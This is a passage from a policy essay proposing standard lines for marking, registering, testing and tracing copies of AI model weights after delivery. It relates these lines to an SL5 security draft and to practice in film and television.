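3. Register: The developer records each identifier with the recipient, delivery date, marking method and file digest. It stores the register and the marking keys away from the weights, and every change needs two people's approval.
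4. Test: Before the developer first uses a marking method, and once a year afterwards, an independent tester confirms that the developer can read the identifier after fine-tuning, four-bit quantisation, pruning and merging.
5. Search and response: The developer searches public model sites every month. Within 24 hours of confirming a match, it preserves its logs, notifies the recipient and opens an incident.
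6. Credit: Marking doesn't count towards a security level or as a layer of protection.

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft reproduces each NIST control, fills in its blanks and adds guidance for AI developers. The six lines could go under SI-20 in the same way.

The scope line depends on a definition of custody. One possible test is whether an outside party could make a readable copy. The scope line still lets the developer mark the copies on its own servers.

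The identifier is random so that a thief who read it would learn nothing without the register. If a company received copies for two sites, each copy would have its own identifier, which could show which site's logs to check first.

The register connects each identifier to a recipient, so a false entry could lead investigators to the wrong company. The two-person rule, which resembles one in the SL5 draft, makes it harder for one employee to alter an entry. The developer could also give an outside party a digest of the register after each delivery, which would make later changes to the register detectable. Recording the marking method helps the developer find copies with an outdated mark if researchers break that method. Thiergart and colleagues want a similar record for incoming data, showing which detector version screened it, so that the organisation can screen it again when detection improves.

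The testing line covers ordinary changes but not deliberate removal. MovieLabs goes further and asks for marks that last as long as the film is watchable. The equivalent for weights would be a mark that lasts as long as the model is useful, but existing evidence doesn't show that developers can achieve this. The tester could try to remove the marks and report the results, without the standard requiring that the marks survive. Drafters would also need to set a pass rate and a limit on false matches. An outside tester matters because a developer has an interest in passing. Thiergart and colleagues face a related problem with secure buildings, since their draft would have a company's own security chief or site manager certify them. They list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

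The fifth line includes a regular search so that marked copies don't go unnoticed. After a match, the developer would notify the recipient without assuming that the recipient was at fault. The next steps should depend on the model. The Broadcast Bridge makes a similar point about television, where the response to a leak depends partly on how valuable the content is and for how long. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, the developer might have to warn the government on the first day.

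Marking is still required under the last line, but an assessor would report it separately, for example as "SL3 met; outside copies not traceable". A developer with that result could claim SL3 but not compliance with the whole standard. A developer with excellent marking but weak access controls couldn't use the marking to reach SL3.
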